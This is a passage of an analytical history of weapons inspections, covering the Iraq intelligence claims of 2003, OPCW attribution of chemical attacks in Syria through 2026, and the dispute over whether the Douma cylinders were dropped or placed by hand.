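Unlike the analysts in Washington, inspectors could visit the factories and ask for the files. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported the results to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, in a statement that appears with that of Blix (2003) in *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*. IAEA staff and a team of centrifuge manufacturing experts had examined design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. This evidence explained the tubes' strict tolerances, which were the best argument that they were meant for centrifuges. Iraq had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets,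 and several committees had changed them as the rocket project stalled and restarted. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. His experts had also checked the magnets that Iraq had declared, and none could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

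Powell replied to ElBaradei at the same meeting that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from wrongly concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme. He also cited a European country whose experts thought the tubes' tolerances too strict for unguided rockets. The 1991 episode was a fair reason to check ElBaradei's work, but it was not evidence of a mistake in it. Analysts in Powell's own department had already answered the point about tolerances on 3 February, when they noted that an American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy and had similar tolerances.

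After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Some questions remained, since Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets in the months before the invasion. The group attributed the strict specifications partly to engineers' fear of a demanding boss. The American dissenters had reached the right answer more than 18 months before ElBaradei's briefing by comparing the tubes with a rocket that Iraq had declared.

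### The Niger documents

In the same briefing, ElBaradei reported that some documents about an alleged uranium sale from Niger to Iraq were fakes. A foreign intelligence service had told the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002 that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. The British government said in September 2002 that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and President George W. Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. Powell left the claim out of his speech eight days later.

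The claim was easy to test once somebody examined the documents. An Italian journalist gave copies to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, and the State Department's intelligence bureau soon had serious doubts about them. CIA analysts did not obtain copies until months later, and meanwhile kept telling officials about the deal without mentioning those doubts. According to the WMD Commission, IAEA staff recognised the forgery immediately when the United States gave them the documents. The signatures and official titles were wrong, and one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The IAEA also compared the documents with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that the specific allegations were unfounded, but he promised to follow up any further evidence. The CIA withdrew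 its reports in April.

He was right to leave the question open, because a forged contract does not show that nobody ever discussed a sale. The Butler review, an official British inquiry of 2004, found that the British claim rested on separate intelligence about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in 1999, and judged the claim well founded. But the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The former head of Iraq's enrichment programme said that the official had gone to invite Niger's president to Iraq. The only uranium offer the group found a record of came from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, and Iraq appears to have turned it down.

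### The mobile laboratories

The evidence for mobile biological laboratories was much harder for inspectors to examine, because it came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He had told Germany's intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in laboratories on trucks. The Germans passed on his account but would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, an arm of the Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost 100 reports from him. It did not try to establish whether he was reliable, which it considered the analysts' job. Powell told the Council that this man had supervised one of the facilities and had been present when an accident killed 12 technicians.

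Powell also cited three supporting sources. US defence intelligence had declared one a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrawn his report. The other two had each supplied a single report on mobile facilities, according to the WMD Commission, and one later retracted it.

There were plenty of warnings about Curveball, but nobody told Powell about them. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that the trucks supposedly used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The only American official who had met Curveball had found him badly hungover. After reading the draft of Powell's speech, that official wrote to the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force that somebody should look into Curveball further. The deputy chief replied the day before the speech that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He told the Senate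 committee that he had got this impression from the newspapers. A CIA division chief remembered telling the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator, but McLaughlin did not remember hearing it.

Blix reported on 7 March that his inspectors had looked for the alleged mobile laboratories at declared and undeclared sites. They had seen mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but nothing banned. These findings could not rule out the alleged laboratories, since trucks could be moved to avoid inspection. CIA analysts had already treated earlier failed searches as evidence of concealment, writing in a memorandum for a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

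By January 2004, travel records had shown that Curveball was not in Iraq when he claimed to have been at one of the facilities, and the CIA withdrew his reports in May. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign of mobile weapons laboratories. It concluded that two trailers captured by coalition troops, which the CIA had called probable germ weapon plants, were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

### The decontamination trucks

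Powell took more of a risk with his satellite photographs, because inspectors knew some of the places in them. He pointed to a truck at a munitions depot, which analysts had identified as a chemical decontamination vehicle, and treated it as a sign of chemical weapons in the bunkers. Blix objected that the activity could have been routine. Powell's own analysts had warned on 31 January that the vehicles were water trucks, which can have legitimate uses. They also thought Iraq might have given UNMOVIC a plausible account of the activity at one site: workers had been moving conventional explosives, and a fire truck is commonly present when they do.

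Inspectors had followed tips from governments to sites where they found only conventional munitions. Blix told the Council that Iraq was moving conventional arms around the country, so such movements did not necessarily involve banned weapons.

An analyst has to know what a site normally looks like to judge whether a photograph of it shows something suspicious. Powell also showed an image of trucks lined up at a vaccine institute two days before inspections resumed, and called this "something we almost never see at this facility". An imagery analyst who had reviewed the site told the Senate committee that he and several colleagues thought the activity was routine. Their agency maintained that it was unusual, and had no procedure for independent review. The Iraq Survey Group found no chemical stockpiles, so the innocent explanation of the trucks at the depot was almost certainly right.

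### What the inquiries concluded about pressure

Four official inquiries, two American and two British, examined the intelligence failure. None found that anyone had ordered an analyst to change a judgement, though many people had suspected that politicians told the agencies what to find. Partly because they had different remits, the inquiries disagree about how much the expectation of war affected the analysis, and about whether the fault lay mainly with the agencies or also with the leaders who used their work.

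The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the main judgements in the October estimate were overstated or not supported by the underlying reports. It blamed "group think", a shared presumption that Iraq had active and growing programmes. It also described a layering effect, in which analysts built one judgement on another and left out the uncertainties of the earlier one. It found no evidence that political pressure had caused these problems. The members endorsed the report unanimously, but the vice chairman, John Rockefeller, said on the day of publication that they disagreed about pressure and that the committee had postponed the question of how officials had used the intelligence. The Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004) reprints the conclusions and his statement.

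The WMD Commission questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them said that political pressure had never altered a judgement. The commissioners thought it legitimate for officials to press analysts with hard questions, even when the officials disliked the answers. They blamed the agencies for letting their suspicion of Iraq harden until analysts in effect demanded evidence that it did not have weapons, but not for the suspicion itself, given Iraq's history. Placing the burden of proof on Iraq was appropriate for the Security Council, but not for analysts trying to work out what weapons Iraq had.

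The commission also found a more mundane reason for some of the lost caveats. Phrases such as "we assess" disappeared when officials tried to harmonise a public paper with a classified estimate they were preparing at the same time. But the president had not authorised the commission to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received, so it could not clear them.

Critics thought that the commission's own evidence contradicted its conclusion. Slate's *The Big Idea* argued that the story of the tubes showed obvious politicisation. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves". But the two had pressed for corrections in late 2003, months after the invasion, so their case shows managers resisting an admission of error and is poor evidence of political interference before the war. The Energy Department's behaviour is more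 suggestive of such interference. It rejected the nuclear explanation of the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, relying partly on the Niger reports. Its analyst insisted that there had been no pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Officials there may have anticipated what their superiors wanted without being told.

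The timing of the agencies' change of mind can support either side of the dispute over undue influence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggested such influence but did not prove it. The agencies had begun raising their estimates of Iraq's biological work in 2000, under President Clinton, when Curveball's reports started to arrive. Their view of the nuclear programme began to change with the tubes in 2001. But in their joint estimates, they said only that Iraq *could* have biological weapons until October 2002, when they said with high confidence that it *had* them. By then, many analysts already thought war inevitable.

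In Britain, the Butler review found no deliberate distortion by the intelligence staff, but it criticised the government's public dossier of September 2002 for leaving out warnings about the limits of the intelligence. The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, reported in 2016 and found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. But it concluded that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that neither intelligence officials nor policymakers had properly examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction.

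### What inspectors need from governments

Inspectors still needed information from the intelligence agencies whose claims they were correcting. Blix recalled that in 1991 several inspections based on one government's information had helped expose important parts of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. He thought inspectors should draw on governments with "eyes in the sky, ears in the ether". According to the United Nations, about a dozen countries had given UNMOVIC potentially useful information by the end of February 2003. One tip led inspectors to the scientist's home where they found the papers on laser enrichment.

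Giving intelligence to inspectors as leads largely solves the problem of secrecy, because a government can keep its source hidden while the inspectors describe whatever they find at the site. The visit also tests the source. If a promising lead produces nothing, the agency that supplied it has reason to trust the source less, unless it simply assumes that Iraq moved the weapons before the inspectors arrived.

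The United States did not give inspectors all its information on suspected weapons sites. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the Senate on 11 February 2003 that inspectors had been told about every site of high or moderate value. The Senate committee later found that public statements to this effect were factually incorrect, and called the CIA's choice of what to share subjective and inconsistent. It also accepted that the agency had met the intent of the administration's policy and had little site information worth acting on. The omissions may have made no difference to what inspectors found, but Powell told the Council in the same weeks that more inspections were not the answer.

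Inspectors' information can also pass improperly to intelligence agencies. UNSCOM had depended on staff and equipment on loan from governments, and had itself listened in on Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications that had little to do with banned weapons. The reports gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying. The reported spying did not make UNSCOM's counts of missiles and shells less accurate. But a state that expects an inspector's notes to help somebody bomb it has a reason to refuse access even if it is hiding nothing, and governments sympathetic to Iraq could now make that argument. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees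 rather than officials on loan.

Blix wanted intelligence to go only from governments to inspectors. He told the Council that international organisations had to analyse such information critically and benefited most when it came from more than one source. In return, governments had to know that UNMOVIC would keep it in strict confidence and show it to very few people. The Americans thought they had four sources on the mobile laboratories, but having several sources helps only if they are independent and honest, which an outside body can rarely establish.

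## Establishing an attack and naming the attacker in Syria

Governments had argued over whether Iraq's banned weapons existed, but not over whose they would be. In Syria, people were dying of chemical poisoning, and the government, rebel groups and the jihadist organisation Islamic State (ISIL) were all fighting there and could blame one another. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and the chemicals it declared left the country in 2014, but reports of gas attacks continued.

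### A mission that could not name the attacker

The FFM began work in 2014 under an agreement between the OPCW's Director-General and the Syrian government. Its investigators were to determine whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that a chemical weapon had been used, and which chemical it was, but not who had used it. This limit was largely needed to get access. According to *Strengthening Global Regimes* (2020), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Syria would not have agreed to the mission if its terms had included attribution. Countries without spy satellites still wanted the mission because the major powers were giving them incompatible accounts of the same events, and they needed somebody to tell them at least whether an attack had happened.

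The limit was hard to observe in practice. To decide whether a gas cylinder was used as a weapon, investigators have to explain how it got there, and saying that it fell from the air comes close to an accusation when only one side has aircraft. The FFM's reports on chlorine attacks in 2014 recorded that witnesses had heard helicopters, and only the government flew helicopters at that stage of the war. Governments that blamed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could cite such passages as though the FFM had named him, although it had no mandate to investigate who was responsible. Syria's allies could truthfully reply that the FFM had blamed nobody. Even The Trench, a specialist website on chemical and biological weapons, refers to the FFM's "determination that Syria bore responsibility" for an attack in 2017, but the FFM was not allowed to determine responsibility.

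### The joint investigation and Khan Shaykhun

In August 2015, UN Security Council Resolution 2235 created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) for one year to identify those involved in chemical attacks "to the greatest extent feasible". The JIM could investigate only cases in which the FFM had found that a chemical weapon had been used, or had probably been used. The Council also required Syria to give the JIM full access to places, people and materials. In November 2016 the Council renewed the JIM's mandate for another year.

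The JIM blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and ISIL for two, at Marea in 2015 and Um-Housh in 2016. Blaming both sides is only weak evidence of impartiality, since no member of the Security Council supported ISIL and accusing it carried no political risk.

The most contested case was Khan Shaykhun, a town in rebel-held north-western Syria where sarin, a nerve agent, killed people on 4 April 2017. In its report of 26 October 2017, the JIM held Syria responsible. It concluded that an aerial bomb had made the crater from which the sarin spread and that Syrian military aircraft were nearby at the time. Impurities in the sarin also suggested that its makers had used an ingredient from Syria's former stockpile. The JIM recorded some irregularities, such as hospital records that timed some admissions before the attack, but judged that they did not undermine its conclusion.

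Russia vetoed a renewal of the JIM's mandate on 24 October, two days before this report came out, so it could not yet have been rejecting the report's evidence. A Council member might reasonably want to read a report before extending the investigators' mandate. But Russia vetoed two more drafts in mid-November, when it had the report, and the JIM ended. Each of the three drafts had at least eleven of the Council's fifteen votes.

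### The vote of 27 June 2018

After the vetoes, governments that wanted to restore attribution turned to the OPCW's Conference, where there is no veto. Eleven of them requested a special session in May 2018, shortly after the alleged attack at Douma and the Western air strikes that followed it. Britain, which blamed Russia for poisoning people in Salisbury with a nerve agent that March, drafted the decision.

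The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records every vote. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and none got more than 23 votes. The Conference then adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, eleven more than the two thirds it needed. McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a review of that year's events, reports that 26 states abstained. Those voting against included Russia, China, Iran and Syria, but also India and South Africa. India objected partly because the OPCW normally decides by consensus, and thought states might invest less in the Convention if majorities began to outvote minorities.

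OPCW member states adopted *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* in 2018. Paragraph 10 requires the Technical Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical weapons use in Syria by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons". The Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) to do this.

| Body | Who created it | Active | Could it name an attacker? |
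| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFM | OPCW Director-General, by agreement with Syria | From 2014 | No |
| JIM | UN Security Council | 2015–2017 | Yes, if the FFM had found use or likely use |
| IIT | OPCW Conference, by 82 votes to 24 | From 2019 | Yes, if the FFM had found use or likely use and the JIM had not reported on the case |

The new power covers only Syria. The decision also affirms the principle that the perpetrators of every chemical attack should be identified. But the Director-General said in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) that authority to identify them everywhere had been "out of the question" in 2018. For an attack in another country, the OPCW can lend experts to a government that asks for help with its own investigation. To do more, the OPCW would need a new decision by the member states.

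The opponents then contested the budget. In October 2018 the OPCW's Executive Council voted 27 to 5 for a budget that included money for attribution, one vote short of two thirds of its 41 members. The Conference passed the budget 99 to 27 in November. It also voted 82 to 30 to reject a Russian and Chinese proposal to send the plans for attribution to a working group.

### Whether the decision was lawful

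Russia called the decision illegitimate, and Syria and Iran argued that it went beyond the Convention. Orakhelashvili (2020), a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, set out the objection in full in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* and concluded that no state had to cooperate with the IIT or accept its findings. The objection starts from the undisputed premise that the OPCW has only the powers its members gave it in the Convention, so a majority cannot vote to give it new ones. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a resolution can follow every voting rule and still exceed an organisation's powers, so the 82 votes for the decision do not by themselves answer the objection. Russia's complaint that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision is weaker, because the Convention counts only members present and voting.

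The objectors then have to show that the Convention does not cover attribution. Orakhelashvili argues that verification concerns whether a state possesses weapons and has declared them truthfully, whereas attribution concerns what it did in a war. But the Convention bans use as well as possession. It also allows the Conference to decide any matter within the Convention's scope and requires it to review compliance, which is hard to do for a ban on use without asking who broke it. The 2018 decision cites a paragraph in the Convention's rules for investigating alleged use, under which inspectors must report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons. A weapon's origin does not always identify the attacker, since rebels can capture a government shell, but the paragraph shows that the drafters did not confine inspectors to counting stockpiles. Orakhelashvili concedes that the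 OPCW's tasks are broadly drafted and that attribution may not be inherently outside them.

Orakhelashvili mainly argues that the Conference gave the job of determining responsibility to the wrong part of the OPCW. The Secretariat's role is to assist, and it must take any doubts about compliance to the Executive Council. Yet Article VIII also requires the Secretariat to carry out "those functions delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council". Orakhelashvili quotes this clause but reads it narrowly, arguing that a secretariat cannot have this kind of function. That argument is weaker because the IIT leaves the compliance verdict to the member states.

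Russia's best-known premise is that attribution belongs to the Security Council. Its representative said that only the Council may coerce states and that attribution is "one of the most important elements of that competency". Under the UN Charter, the Council does have sole authority to order sanctions or force against a state, but naming an attacker does not order either. Even Orakhelashvili accepts that ascertaining liability is not an enforcement action and that the Council has no monopoly on it. He makes a practical point instead, that the Council could order Syria to give the JIM access, while the OPCW could not give the IIT that power. This difference affects how much evidence the IIT could collect, but has little bearing on whether it was allowed to investigate.

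Russia concluded from these premises that attribution required an amendment to the Convention. No amendment was needed if the Convention already allows the Conference to delegate the task. The majority's argument seems stronger, mainly because of the delegation clause. Its weak point is control over the Secretariat. India complained that the decision gave the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers", and Orakhelashvili asks what would happen if the Secretariat got an attribution wrong and the Conference could not agree to say so. The decision requires regular reports to the Executive Council but has no procedure for correcting errors in them.

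Even a complete legal victory for Russia would not have cleared Syria, because the investigators could have lacked the authority to name the attacker and still named the right one. Russia has kept to its position, and TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025) quotes Russia's envoy repeating it in October 2025.

### Evidence gathered from a distance

Russia also objected to the evidence, and a sound objection of this kind could show that a finding is false. Assad's government kept the IIT out, so the team was investigating from afar, and the events were already several years old. Some of the testimony came from the White Helmets, volunteer rescuers whom Russia accused of staging attacks. Russia brought people to the OPCW to contradict them.

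A sample's chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held it between the ground and the laboratory. An unbroken record makes it hard for anyone to swap or contaminate the sample unnoticed. If a rescue worker collects soil and hands it to inspectors in another country days later, the inspectors have only that person's word for what happened to it before then, which weakens the evidence. The OPCW's scientific advisers set up a working group, which first met in February 2018, on the broader question of how investigators can validate evidence and trace where it has been.

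Chemistry can make up for some of the missing record. Sarin contains impurities that depend on its ingredients and how it was made, so a forger who wanted to frame Syria would have needed sarin made in Syria's way. At Khan Shaykhun, the Syrian government gave the FFM samples of its own from the town, and those contained sarin too. This makes it very unlikely that opposition volunteers fabricated the evidence of sarin, but it does not show who released it. Chemistry helps less with chlorine, because it is a common industrial chemical.

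Investigators can also compare different kinds of evidence. For its first report, published in April 2020, the IIT prioritised 9 of 33 eligible incidents and began with three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. It interviewed 20 people, used the records of the FFM and the JIM, and obtained videos, satellite images, munitions analysis and laboratory results. A gap in the custody of one sample matters less if bomb fragments and medical reports independently support the same conclusion. But, as with the sources on Iraq's mobile laboratories, ten witnesses from one organisation provide much weaker evidence than ten with no connection to each other. The White Helmets' ties to the opposition were a reason to seek corroboration, but did not by themselves justify rejecting the evidence the group supplied.

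According to SIPRI, the IIT also examined whether somebody had staged the Ltamenah attacks or a rogue unit had carried them out, and explained why it rejected both possibilities. It compared its standard of proof to the one that justifies an arrest, yet it still could not name individuals, so working from a distance did limit its findings. Although Assad's government was to blame for that distance, each attribution still has to be judged on the evidence the investigators had.

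### Suspension and restoration

The Ltamenah report led to the OPCW's first serious penalty against Syria. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in Ltamenah, declare any others it still had, and resolve the gaps in its 2013 declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in OPCW bodies. Syria remained a member with all its obligations and could still attend meetings.

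Assad fell in December 2024. In February 2025 the new authorities told the Director-General that they recognised all the OPCW's mandates, including the IIT's, and inspectors began visiting sites in March. They had 26 declared locations to consider and information about more than 100 others. In January and March 2026 the authorities handed over 37 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents, according to the April issue of the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

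In the May issue, the OPCW (2026) reported that its team had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites in the northern coastal and central areas. The team had also found chemicals and equipment, which it was still analysing, and thousands more pages of documents. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, counted more than 70 bombs and rockets and identified ingredients for sarin, although the OPCW had not yet said what the chemicals were.

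Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026 to add facilities, munitions and materials. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors. Syria had not met the condition set in 2021, which was to complete everything demanded of it in 2020. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised about the declaration were still open ten days before the decision. States had changed the test the previous November, when the Conference let the Council decide "taking into account any progress made" and added that this set no precedent. The restoration was thus a defensible political judgement that the new government deserved trust and encouragement, but it would be wrong to cite it as a technical finding that Syria's chemical weapons are gone.

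### What the discoveries settle

The 2026 discoveries confirm that Syria's original declaration was incomplete. The Secretariat had said for years that it could not accept the declaration as accurate. Syria's new rulers have an interest in blaming Assad, so their word alone would be weaker evidence, but the inspectors saw the munitions themselves.

The gaps in Iraq's declarations had turned out to hide no stockpiles. The gaps in Syria's were more alarming because there was evidence that the government had used chemical weapons after it was supposed to have given them up. The 2018 Conference reasoned that if Syria had dropped sarin in 2017, it must have kept some, or the means to make it. Years before anyone found an undeclared stock, those who accepted the finding on Khan Shaykhun were nearly certain that one existed.

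The inference is much weaker in the other direction. A hidden bomb shows that Syria could have carried out a sarin attack and refutes the defence that it had nothing left to attack with. It does not show that a particular aircraft dropped a similar bomb on a particular morning. It is even weaker evidence about chlorine attacks, because anyone could have obtained chlorine. Someone who thought the evidence on a given attack was poor should now think Syria's guilt somewhat more likely, but would still need evidence about that attack.

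In October 2026 the head of a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks said that Syria had submitted about 100,000 documents to the OPCW, covering how the programme made, stored and moved chemicals and who ordered their use. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) takes his account from the Syrian state news agency. If he was counting pages, as the OPCW does, the total had roughly doubled since the spring. He also said that Syria had provided lists of witnesses whom the IIT had asked for. If the documents include flight logs or orders from 2017, they would be a hard test of the conclusions that investigators reached from a distance, because such records could contradict them.

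Syria is destroying the weapons. The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November that its teams had verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The first missile followed later that month, according to Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*. Old chemical munitions are dangerous to keep, but they are also evidence. Abdulghany wants inspectors to document each site and take samples, with a proper chain of custody, before anything is destroyed, so that prosecutors can compare the bombs with fragments from the attacks.

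## The physical evidence at Douma and its rival readings

In April 2018 Douma, about ten kilometres north-east of Damascus, was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta. Talks on its surrender broke down on 6 April and heavy bombing resumed. On the evening of 7 April, reports of a chemical attack spread online, with videos of bodies in an apartment block and of a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. The rebel group Jaysh al-Islam agreed to surrender the next morning. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response to the attack.

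FFM inspectors first entered the block on 21 April. They could measure the damage and take their own samples, which they had been unable to do at Khan Shaykhun. But the dead were already in mass graves. The OPCW considered exhuming them and received a list of conditions from Syria, but dropped the idea because so much time had passed.

### Two cylinders

The FFM called the apartment block Location 2. The cylinder lay on a third-floor roof terrace with its valve broken off and its nozzle over a 66-by-50-centimetre hole in the concrete. Witnesses told the inspectors that 43 people had died, and videos show most of the bodies, on several floors and in front of the building. Bellingcat's *Open Source Survey of Alleged Chemical Attacks in Douma* (2018) counted at least 34 bodies in the footage.

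About 400 metres away, at Location 4, a similar cylinder lay on a bed in a top-floor apartment. The building was empty that night and nobody died there. The hole in the bedroom ceiling measured 166 by 105 centimetres and was towards the corner of the room opposite the bed. This cylinder still had its valve.

Each cylinder was about 1.4 metres long and 35 centimetres wide. A steel cradle with tail fins and wheels was still attached to the one on the bed, and a mangled cradle lay beside the one on the terrace.

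### What the two investigations concluded

For the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (1 March 2019), the mission interviewed 39 witnesses and had laboratories analyse 44 of its 129 samples. The report found "reasonable grounds that the use of a toxic chemical as a weapon took place". It said the chemical contained reactive chlorine and was likely molecular chlorine (chlorine gas). The laboratories found no trace of nerve agents.

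The FFM did not reach several of the conclusions that people associate with this report. It thought it only "possible" that the cylinders were the source of the chlorine. Without autopsies it could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical, so it did not conclude that chlorine had killed anyone. Its experts found the damage at Location 2 consistent with the cylinder having made the hole, but the FFM did not conclude that an aircraft had dropped the cylinder. When Russia disputed the idea of an air drop, the OPCW (2019) replied that the FFM had made no statement about aircraft or altitude, which lay outside its mandate.

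The IIT reached those conclusions nearly four years later, in a report the OPCW (2023) published on 27 January 2023. It assessed statements from 66 witnesses, data on 70 samples and more than 19,000 files, and engaged ten outside experts and specialists. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40, and that chlorine from the cylinder at Location 2 killed 43 people, whose names it has.

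### Dropped or placed by hand

Ian Henderson, a long-time OPCW employee, had come to a different view of the cylinders. His 15-page assessment is dated 27 February 2019 and is the subject of a chapter in al-bab's *Denying the Obvious*. The assessment leaked in May 2019, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020).

Henderson judged it more probable that somebody had placed both cylinders by hand. For Location 2, he simulated falls from 500 metres or more, and the cylinder went through the concrete. The real one had stayed on the terrace, so he concluded that somebody had most likely put it in an existing hole. For Location 4, he could find no way for the cylinder to pass through the roof with its valve intact, or to bounce sideways onto the bed. If he was right, somebody on the ground arranged the scene, in an area that rebels controlled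 until 8 April.

The argument about Location 2 depends almost entirely on height. Without air resistance, an object dropped from height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared.

| Drop height | Impact speed without air resistance | Why the height matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 m | 18 m/s | The tallest building next to Location 4 |
| 175 m | 59 m/s | The IIT's estimate for Location 2 if the cylinder hit the terrace directly |
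| 500 m | 99 m/s | The lowest drop Henderson modelled |
| 1,000 m | 140 m/s | The IIT's upper limit for Location 4 |
| 2,000 m | 198 m/s | The lowest height at which Syrian helicopters cross towns, according to Russia |

Air resistance lowers these speeds somewhat. The IIT's trajectory expert calculated about 55 metres a second for a drop from 175 metres, and its ballistics expert found that a cylinder hitting nose-down at that speed would leave a crater like the one on the terrace. The IIT therefore replied that Henderson's simulation showed, at best, that the cylinder had fallen from less than 500 metres, and that he had given no reason for his minimum. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) makes the same criticism.

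This explains the hole well, but only if the helicopter flew very low. Russia argued that a helicopter at 200 metres over a combat zone would certainly be shot down. The IIT's own Ltamenah report had suggested that helicopters could reduce the danger from the ground by flying at about 4,000 metres. The IIT answered that the Douma flight took place after sunset and that pilots and military analysts considered a height of up to 1,000 metres feasible. A low flight was therefore possible, but the evidence that one took place is the damage itself. Neither Syria nor Russia gave the IIT any flight data.

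The IIT also allowed for a higher drop at Location 2. The wall above the terrace was damaged, and a cylinder that hit it first would have lost speed before reaching the floor. In that case, nobody can calculate a maximum height.

Russia argued that a 120-millimetre mortar or artillery shell had made the hole on the terrace, citing soot, fragment marks on the balcony walls and similar holes in neighbouring roofs. A witness told the FFM that somebody had lit a fire in the room below after the attack, reportedly to get rid of the chemical, which would account for the soot. The IIT found no shell fragments and no fragment marks on the lower walls, and judged that the marks higher up did not fit an explosion at the crater. It did not say what had caused those marks or discuss the holes in the other roofs. Those holes are relevant because anyone staging an attack could have chosen among them.

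The cylinder's condition is harder to reconcile with placement by hand. Its paint had a grid of scratches that matched a metal mesh on the terrace, and a broken piece of the valve was still screwed into the neck. Anyone who had damaged the cylinder elsewhere would also have had to match the scratches to the mesh on that roof.

At Location 4, Henderson's objection about size was partly correct. The IIT estimated that the cylinder and cradle were 167.5 centimetres long before impact, slightly longer than the hole. But the fins had bent on impact and the tail of the cradle had torn, which left a length of about 150 centimetres with the valve in place. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs events from images, compared the FFM's dimensions with Henderson's and put its digital models of both sites online so others can test the fit.

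The official account is weakest in explaining how the cylinder ended up on the bed. The IIT's ballistics expert thought that it could have lost most of its speed in the roof, turned over, hit the floor gently and bounced diagonally across the room. The IIT calls this "conceivable" and "possible" in its detailed discussion, but states the bounce as a fact in its findings. It had no direct evidence for the bounce, only damage to a wardrobe and a shower unit that was consistent with it. Before either investigation had finished, al-bab (2018) raised the simpler possibility that somebody may have put the cylinder on the bed after it came through the roof. This would not have been easy, because the cylinder would have weighed nearly 300 kilograms with its cradle and a full load. But even if somebody moved it, it could still have been dropped from the air, so disproving the bounce would not prove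 that the attack was staged.

The cylinder's flat landing also needed explaining, because tail fins are meant to turn a falling object nose-down. The IIT's expert simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and found that a cylinder pushed out of a helicopter tail-first could still be swinging when it hit the roof. In one pair of simulations from 175 metres, a cylinder that left the helicopter at 101 degrees landed flat, and one that left at 105 degrees landed nose-down. The same flight could therefore have produced both impacts. But because a four-degree change can produce either result, neither landing is strong evidence for the model.

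Henderson disagreed with three studies that the FFM had commissioned from experts in three countries, though al-bab (2019) notes that he used the same data. The OPCW has not published the studies, so outsiders know them only from summaries. According to the IIT, all three concluded that the cylinder at Location 2 had made the crater, but the experts differed on how far it had fallen because they disagreed about whether it had hit the wall first. The IIT does not name its own experts either, but it gives the mass, dimensions and balance of the cylinder they modelled, so another engineer could repeat much of the work.

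Nobody can now examine the cylinders again. Syria reported in July 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them both.

### Chlorine gas or bleach

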